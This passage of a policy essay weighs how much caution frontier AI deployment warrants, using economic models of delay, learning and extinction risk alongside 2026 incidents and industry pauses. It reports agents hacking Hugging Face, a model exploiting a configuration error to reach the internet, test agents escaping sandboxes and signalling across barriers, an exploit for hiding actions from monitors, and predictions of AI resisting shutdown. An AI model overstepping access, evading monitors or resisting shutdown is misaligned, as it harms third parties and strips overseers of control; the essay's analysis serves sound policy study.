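Companies have good reason to announce benefits quickly. Alpöge published his proof in the same week that Anthropic first sold shares to the public. Companies are slower to disclose incidents. The security company Manifold has listed 59 publicly reported cases between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents took harmful actions that their operators didn't intend. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, companies took a median of 70 days to disclose these cases and fully explained the cause in 24% of them.

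A company can limit even an outside investigation. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, although the behaviour had begun in May.

Other incentives, however, make harmful surprises more visible than helpful ones. Rogue agents make better news stories than agents that save an office an hour a week. Manifold sells protection against AI agents, so it has a reason to count incidents generously. Its list also excludes, by definition, agents that did something useful without being asked. AI safety researchers look for bad behaviour and publish what they find.

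Nobody knows which incentives are stronger, and the answer affects how strongly the reports count as evidence. If a bad surprise were five times as likely to become public as a good one, 92% of the surprises people hear about would be bad if Ann were right, and 68% if Ben were. Each reported bad surprise would then favour Ann by only about 1.35 to 1. If companies kept most harm quiet, so that a bad surprise was only a fifth as likely to become public as a good one, the percentages would be 32% and 8%, and each reported bad surprise would favour her by 4 to 1.

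With so few clear surprises and so much doubt about what goes unreported, the record doesn't support either Ann or Ben with any confidence. It is even weaker evidence about rare, very large effects, because nothing on the list did damage on the scale of the ozone hole.

These cases are better evidence of how quickly developers notice a problem than of whether surprises lean toward harm. OpenAI caught the sycophantic update within days of releasing it to the public. The behaviour behind the Hugging Face breach developed for more than two months inside the company's own research systems, where its staff could have been watching. If agents become more capable, a two-month delay will give them time to do more harm.

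## What caution about deploying frontier AI would the argument justify?

People can argue for caution about frontier AI on the grounds that some mistakes are hard to undo, that we may learn something by waiting, or that a few outcomes would be ruinous. These arguments don't require showing that AI's unforeseen consequences are more likely to be harmful than beneficial. How much caution they justify depends on facts about AI, which differ between training a model, using it inside a company and releasing it to the public.

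### What can be undone

A language model consists mainly of its *weights*, the billions of numbers set during training. A company can *host* the model, keeping the weights on its own computers and letting customers send requests. If a hosted model turns out badly, the company can withdraw it, as OpenAI did with the sycophantic version of ChatGPT. If the company instead publishes the weights, or someone steals them, anyone who obtains them can copy the model and remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies.

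Withdrawing a hosted model doesn't undo all its effects. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, suggest that once schools rely on language models for teaching, it may be impossible to remove them, even if they turn out to harm learning. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, also worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents as badly behaved as the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the whole internet with a persistent *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers. Switching off the original model might not remove the programs it had planted. The timing is Amodei's guess, but ordinary computer worms already work this way.

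A frontier AI system can be dangerous before its public release. The Hugging Face break-in began in an internal test, so a rule that delayed only public releases would not have prevented it.

### Acemoglu and Lensman on waiting

Acemoglu and Lensman ask how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that may turn out to have many harmful uses. Their model works as follows:

1. Each sector of the economy can use an old technology or a new one. They start out equally good, but the new one improves faster.
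2. There is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming. If it is, it will take 20 years to arrive on average.
3. When the disaster arrives, each sector using the new technology has a 50% chance of being stuck with it. The damage in a sector is between one and five times its output.
4. Every year without a disaster makes it less likely that there will ever be one.
5. A sector should switch once its yearly gain from the new technology exceeds the expected loss. That loss is the chance that the disaster arrives this year, times the chance of being stuck, times the value of everything the sector would then lose.

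The old technology grows by 2% a year. With these numbers, their formula gives the following results for two possible growth rates of the new one:

| Years without a disaster | Chance that one is still coming | Sectors using the new technology, if it grows 2.6% a year | If it grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

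After the early years, a faster-growing technology spreads more slowly. Because damage grows with the technology's capabilities, faster growth can mean more harm in sectors that can't stop using it. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable relative to the next few years, so a short delay matters less. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output, the faster-growing technology spreads more quickly instead.

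Nobody in this model is risk averse, so the reason for waiting is option value.

The decades in the table aren't a forecast for AI. Acemoglu and Lensman chose 20% by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to allow for lesser disasters. The pace of adoption also depends heavily on how soon a disaster would become apparent. If that took 2 years on average instead of 20, the slower-growing technology would reach every sector in under 12 years. Some of frontier AI's unwelcome effects have appeared within months.

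The model includes only a bad surprise, which looks pessimistic, but adding a good one wouldn't necessarily change the advice to delay. Suppose there were also a 20% chance that the technology would suddenly become far more useful. If sectors that had waited could adopt it then, they would lose nothing by waiting, whereas sectors stuck with a disaster couldn't escape it by reversing their decision. Under these conditions, someone could favour delay even if they expected surprises to be good on average.

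The case for delay requires that people can learn about the technology's harms whether or not anyone uses it. Acemoglu and Lensman assume they can, arguing that many misuses can be recognized without widespread adoption. They acknowledge that early use might instead speed up learning, which could justify experiments in a few sectors.

### Gans on learning from use

The economist Joshua Gans starts from the opposite assumption, that regulators learn about harms only from real-world use. In *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (2025), he finds that this generally favours faster adoption. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of his work, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers. It is hard to find out in a laboratory, for example, how millions of students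 will change their habits.

A simpler calculation than his shows why the source of the learning matters. Suppose a technology would bring 10 units of benefit a year for ten years, but has an even chance of also doing 30 units of harm a year. After one year of use, people will know whether it is harmful, and will stop using it if it is.

| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Wait a year, and learn the answer without using it | 45 |
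| Use it in a tenth of the economy for a year, then decide | 44.5 |
| Use it everywhere for a year, then decide | 40 |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, then use it everywhere for a year and decide | 35 |
| Use it everywhere with no way to stop | −50 |

Waiting is the best choice if it reveals the answer. Otherwise it only wastes a year, and even full adoption is better. The harm is likely and large enough to give the first year of full use an expected value of −5, but people accept that loss to find out whether they can have nine good years.

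In this calculation, learning by use helps only if people notice the harm in time to stop. If they didn't notice it until the ten years were over, adopting everywhere would be worth −50, the same as if they couldn't stop. Gans's argument therefore applies to harms that users or regulators would notice fairly soon, but not to the slow harms that testing tends to miss.

In this example, a small trial is nearly as good as free information, as long as the harm is visible at that scale. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause, so that people can find harms while they can still limit the damage. He accepts that AI's unintended consequences may be hard to reverse. His advice is closer to a staged release than to unrestricted use.

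Like Acemoglu and Lensman, Gans is concerned with uncertain harms. Neither his recommendation to adopt nor theirs to delay requires assuming that surprises are good or bad on average. They disagree about where information about those harms comes from.

Much of what is known about frontier AI's unforeseen consequences has come from experiments on the models, rather than from the passage of time or public use. Researchers discovered emergent misalignment, for example, by training a model and questioning it. Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying them would have done little to solve alignment. He calls today's models an "almost endless gold mine of insight", and thinks an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk.

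This is a case for postponing the next model while people study the existing ones. The case is weaker for risks that only the next model would have. As Amodei's own comparison with bacteria suggests, today's models may in a few years seem just as poor a guide to their successors.

### Jones on growth and extinction

In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks when people should continue rapid AI progress and when they should stop it, if it could make them much richer but could also kill everyone. For the simplest version of his reasoning, suppose that utility, a number for how good life is, equals 6 at today's standard of living and rises with the logarithm of consumption.

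1. Each year of AI raises consumption by about 10%, which adds 0.1 to utility.
2. Each year also carries a 1% chance of extinction, which would destroy all utility. At first, the expected loss is 1% of 6, or 0.06, so it is worth continuing.
3. As people get richer they have more to lose. After 40 years utility reaches 10, the expected loss from another year is 0.1, and they should stop.

By then the survivors would be about 55 times as rich, but the chance of extinction along the way would have been 33%. Few people would accept that bargain, and it is no longer optimal after a small change in the assumptions. Suppose that utility is 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's. Utility still starts at 6, and the first year of growth still adds about 0.1, but later growth adds much less. People should then stop after about four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and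 have taken a 4% chance of extinction. If the annual risk is 2%, they should never start under either utility function.

Acemoglu and Lensman note that Jones's answer depends crucially on how risk averse people are and on whether the utility they can get from consumption has an upper limit. In the second version it does, with utility always staying below 7. However rich AI made everyone, that wealth could not justify a one-time extinction risk of more than one in seven. Even a gigantic unforeseen economic benefit would do little to change this. Unforeseen medical benefits could do more. If AI doubled people's lifespans without reducing the value of each year, they could break even at a 50% risk. But that counts only people alive now, and someone who also cares about future generations would accept far less risk.

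Jones's calculation doesn't depend on whether surprises are mostly bad. Jones assumes that people already know the chance of extinction and what they would gain by accepting that risk, so the danger belongs to K. The calculation is useful to someone who believes that AI could cause extinction and can roughly estimate the odds, but it can't be used to estimate them.

The online post *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* extends Jones's analysis to decisions about pausing AI. An error in the original code hid some cases in which a pause was the best choice. So even when people agree on a model, the conclusions they draw from it can be fragile.

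### Whether ruin is plausible, and whether refusal avoids it

No recorded harm from AI has so far come close to ruin. The case for taking that risk seriously rests on reasoning about more capable systems, such as Omohundro's prediction that they would resist being switched off. AI also has the features that worried Taleb and colleagues, since people can copy software instantly and most important institutions are connected to the same networks. But as with GM crops, the damage would count as ruin only if it were permanent. That would most plausibly happen if people lost control of systems more capable than those trying to stop them.

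Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, dispute this picture in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and think people can control it without drastic measures. They also argue that measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make matters worse if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology. For example, restricting AI to a few trusted companies would concentrate power and leave society dependent on them.

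Their view has some support, since businesses usually need years to reorganize around a new tool. It is less reassuring about harms that don't depend on widespread adoption, such as the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

Refusing to go ahead may not remove the danger. Suppose a careful developer would bring a 2% risk of ruin and a careless rival 5%. If the careful developer stops and there is a 60% chance that the rival continues, the total risk is 3%, higher than the 2% if the careful developer had gone ahead and kept the rival out. If an international agreement cut the chance of a rival continuing to 10%, the risk would be 0.5%. The case for refusing is therefore much stronger for countries acting together than for one company acting alone.

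Amodei (2026) reasons this way in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. The argument that others might build it first is convenient for anyone in a race, because each participant can tell itself that the others are less careful. It also assumes that going ahead stops a rival from building AI first, when it may only make the rival hurry.

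### What the 2026 pauses were for

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September because one of its research models had used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from their restricted environments. The agents exploited previously unknown software flaws, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate across the barriers meant to separate them, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

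The pause began with a known type of failure and turned up flaws that nobody had listed. Like the study in Grant and Quiggin's model, it had a limited cost, and the company could act on what it found. But a search of this kind doesn't show how much remains undiscovered. In a separate review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

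In November, Anthropic postponed *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, for its next generation of models, though no incident had caused the delay. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the company moved the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to protect the weights better and improve alignment. Amodei said he would extend the delay if progress was unsatisfactory. These precautions address risks the company can name, so they too belong mostly to K, and neither company stopped merely because it couldn't foresee every effect.

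One of Amodei's reasons for slowing the whole industry comes closer to that objection. He says AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems now help build their successors. If this *recursive self-improvement* continued unchecked, it could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. Like Jonas's gap between power and foresight, faster progress wouldn't by itself make surprises worse on average. But it would make them worse by letting harm grow further before anyone noticed.

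Amodei proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop a more advanced one, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Anthropic is trying a voluntary 14-day version. During that time it may use the new model for safety and security work, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

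OpenAI took two months to recognize the behaviour behind the Hugging Face breach, which suggests that a 14-day wait is too short. A 90-day wait would have covered that period, but it would have helped only if someone had searched for the behaviour.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed a different limit in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's second essay. They call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. UA.News explains that a company would have to show it could handle the risks of one level of capability before moving to the next, and that the first test would be whether people can see and understand what the model is doing.

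This improves on simply objecting that nobody knows what a system will do, because a company could pass or fail the test. But the plan has a practical weakness. OpenAI wants to measure a model's capability by how well it predicts text, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories calculate this differently. OpenAI also doesn't explain what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

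### What a delay costs

Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If he is right, a long delay would lead to many deaths. He mentions that his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He still wants to slow down because he thinks the extra safety is worth more than the lost time.

The cost of a delay depends heavily on what is delayed. Suppose existing AI brings benefits of $1 trillion a year and the next generation would add 10%. Postponing the next generation by six weeks would cost about $11.5 billion. If a careless release could do $500 billion of damage, the delay breaks even if it cuts the chance of that damage by about 2.3 percentage points. Switching off existing models for six weeks would cost about $115 billion, so it would need to cut the chance by about 23 points. The $11.5 billion figure assumes that developers catch up afterwards.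 If every later model also arrives six weeks late, the cost recurs with each one.

Anthropic and OpenAI chose the kind of delay that sacrifices less. According to the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол*, both kept releasing frontier models after September and said they were slowing their work, not stopping it. UA.News adds that Anthropic continued smaller-scale research, which will make up for part of its delay.

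Pauses have unforeseen effects too, and at least one was good. While testing its defences, OpenAI found a flaw in Brotli, a data-compression tool that many web systems use. Attackers could have used the flaw to run their own programs on those systems. Brotli's developers have since released updated versions.

Bad effects of a pause are just as easy to imagine. Researchers might leave a company that has paused for one that hasn't, or companies might save up improvements and release them all at once, giving people less time to adjust.

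Rules can also discourage useful work they weren't meant to affect. An earlier version of Gans's paper, Gans (2024), cites Galasso and Luo's finding that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% once it seemed product liability might be extended. The figure doesn't show how much patients lost, since some of the abandoned implants might have been harmful. But it suggests that uncertainty about future rules can slow innovation.

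### Matching policies to reasons

The policies under discussion range from a permanent ban to release without restrictions, and each depends on different facts.

| Policy | What has to be true | Where frontier AI comes closest |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Surprises are bad enough to outweigh K, or refusal carries a smaller risk of ruin | Systems that people couldn't control or withdraw |
| Delay | The next step is hard to undo, and people will learn something before taking it | Publishing weights, or training a much more capable model |
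| Staged release | Harm becomes visible while few people use the model | New hosted models |
| Monitored use with a fallback option | Somebody notices the harm early and can stop it cheaply | Agents, inside and outside the companies that build them |
| Unrestricted release | Users drop what hurts them, and little harm falls on others | Tools with narrow, familiar uses |

Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a ban on superintelligent AI. Common Dreams quotes Casar as arguing that people "must ban AI too powerful for humans to control". If a system really were uncontrollable, there would be no fallback, so the case for refusing it wouldn't depend on how surprises usually turn out. But nobody has shown how to tell in advance which systems would be uncontrollable, and a ban that other countries ignored could leave the risk in place. This case for refusal also doesn't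 apply to models that companies can monitor and withdraw today.

President Trump has refused to slow development. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, from the commentator Alberto's newsletter, quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". This is a reason to fear the consequences of slowing down, and Amodei partly shares that fear. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he doesn't want a slowdown to let China overtake the United States and its allies, and that he supports restrictions on selling China advanced chips. But winning the race is valuable only if the winner can control what it has built. The race is also little reason to reject precautions that barely affect a country's lead, such as giving outside evaluators the same access as employees. Amodei says that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which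 Trump and several technology companies signed in September, advocated similar steps.

The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper quoted by Alberto, called the proposed slowdown an attempt to curb China's AI development. UA.News reports that critics in the United States accuse Anthropic of wanting rules that would protect it from competitors. The proposal could be sound even if the company's motives are selfish, but these suspicions make it harder to get the broad agreement that a slowdown needs.

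Elon Musk, whose company xAI also builds frontier models, suggested a compromise. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he thinks research probably won't slow but companies can withhold new capabilities from the public. This would prevent some misuse, but it wouldn't stop agents from misbehaving inside a company, and the public would miss the chance to learn what Gans expects people to learn from use.

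Staged release makes better use of both kinds of learning. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a government can do better than leaving companies alone by using a *regulatory sandbox*, which lets sectors where the technology could do little damage use it freely and makes the others wait until a set date. Without such a rule, companies would adopt too quickly, because they ignore some of the damage to other people. Officials can't rank sectors by harms that nobody has thought of, but they can ask how far a failure would spread and how easily people could go back to the old method. On both counts, a translation service is a safer place to start than a power grid.

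The same approach suits the publication of model weights. A company could host a model first, let outside researchers examine it, and publish the weights only after a period of use without serious problems. This would delay the benefits of open models, which others can inspect, adapt and run without depending on one company. But publishing weights is irreversible, and waiting would let people do most of their learning about the model first.

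Policymakers will often have to choose before the evidence is complete. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this an "evidence dilemma" because early action may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive proof may leave society exposed. The dilemma is less severe for measures that are easy to reverse and that produce evidence themselves, such as requiring companies to report incidents. The reports would help to show how often AI agents misbehave, and officials could drop the requirement if agents turned out to be harmless.

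For agents, the most important question is how reliable the monitoring has to be. Suppose that using a system brings benefits of 10, and that there is a 10% chance of a bad surprise, which does harm of 5 if monitors catch it and 200 if they don't. The system is worth using if monitors catch more than about 51% of such surprises. If an uncaught surprise from a more capable system would do harm of 2,000, and everything else stayed the same, monitors would have to catch more than about 95%. So a company whose monitoring was good enough for one generation of models can't assume that it will be good enough for the next, even if the new models are no more likely to misbehave.
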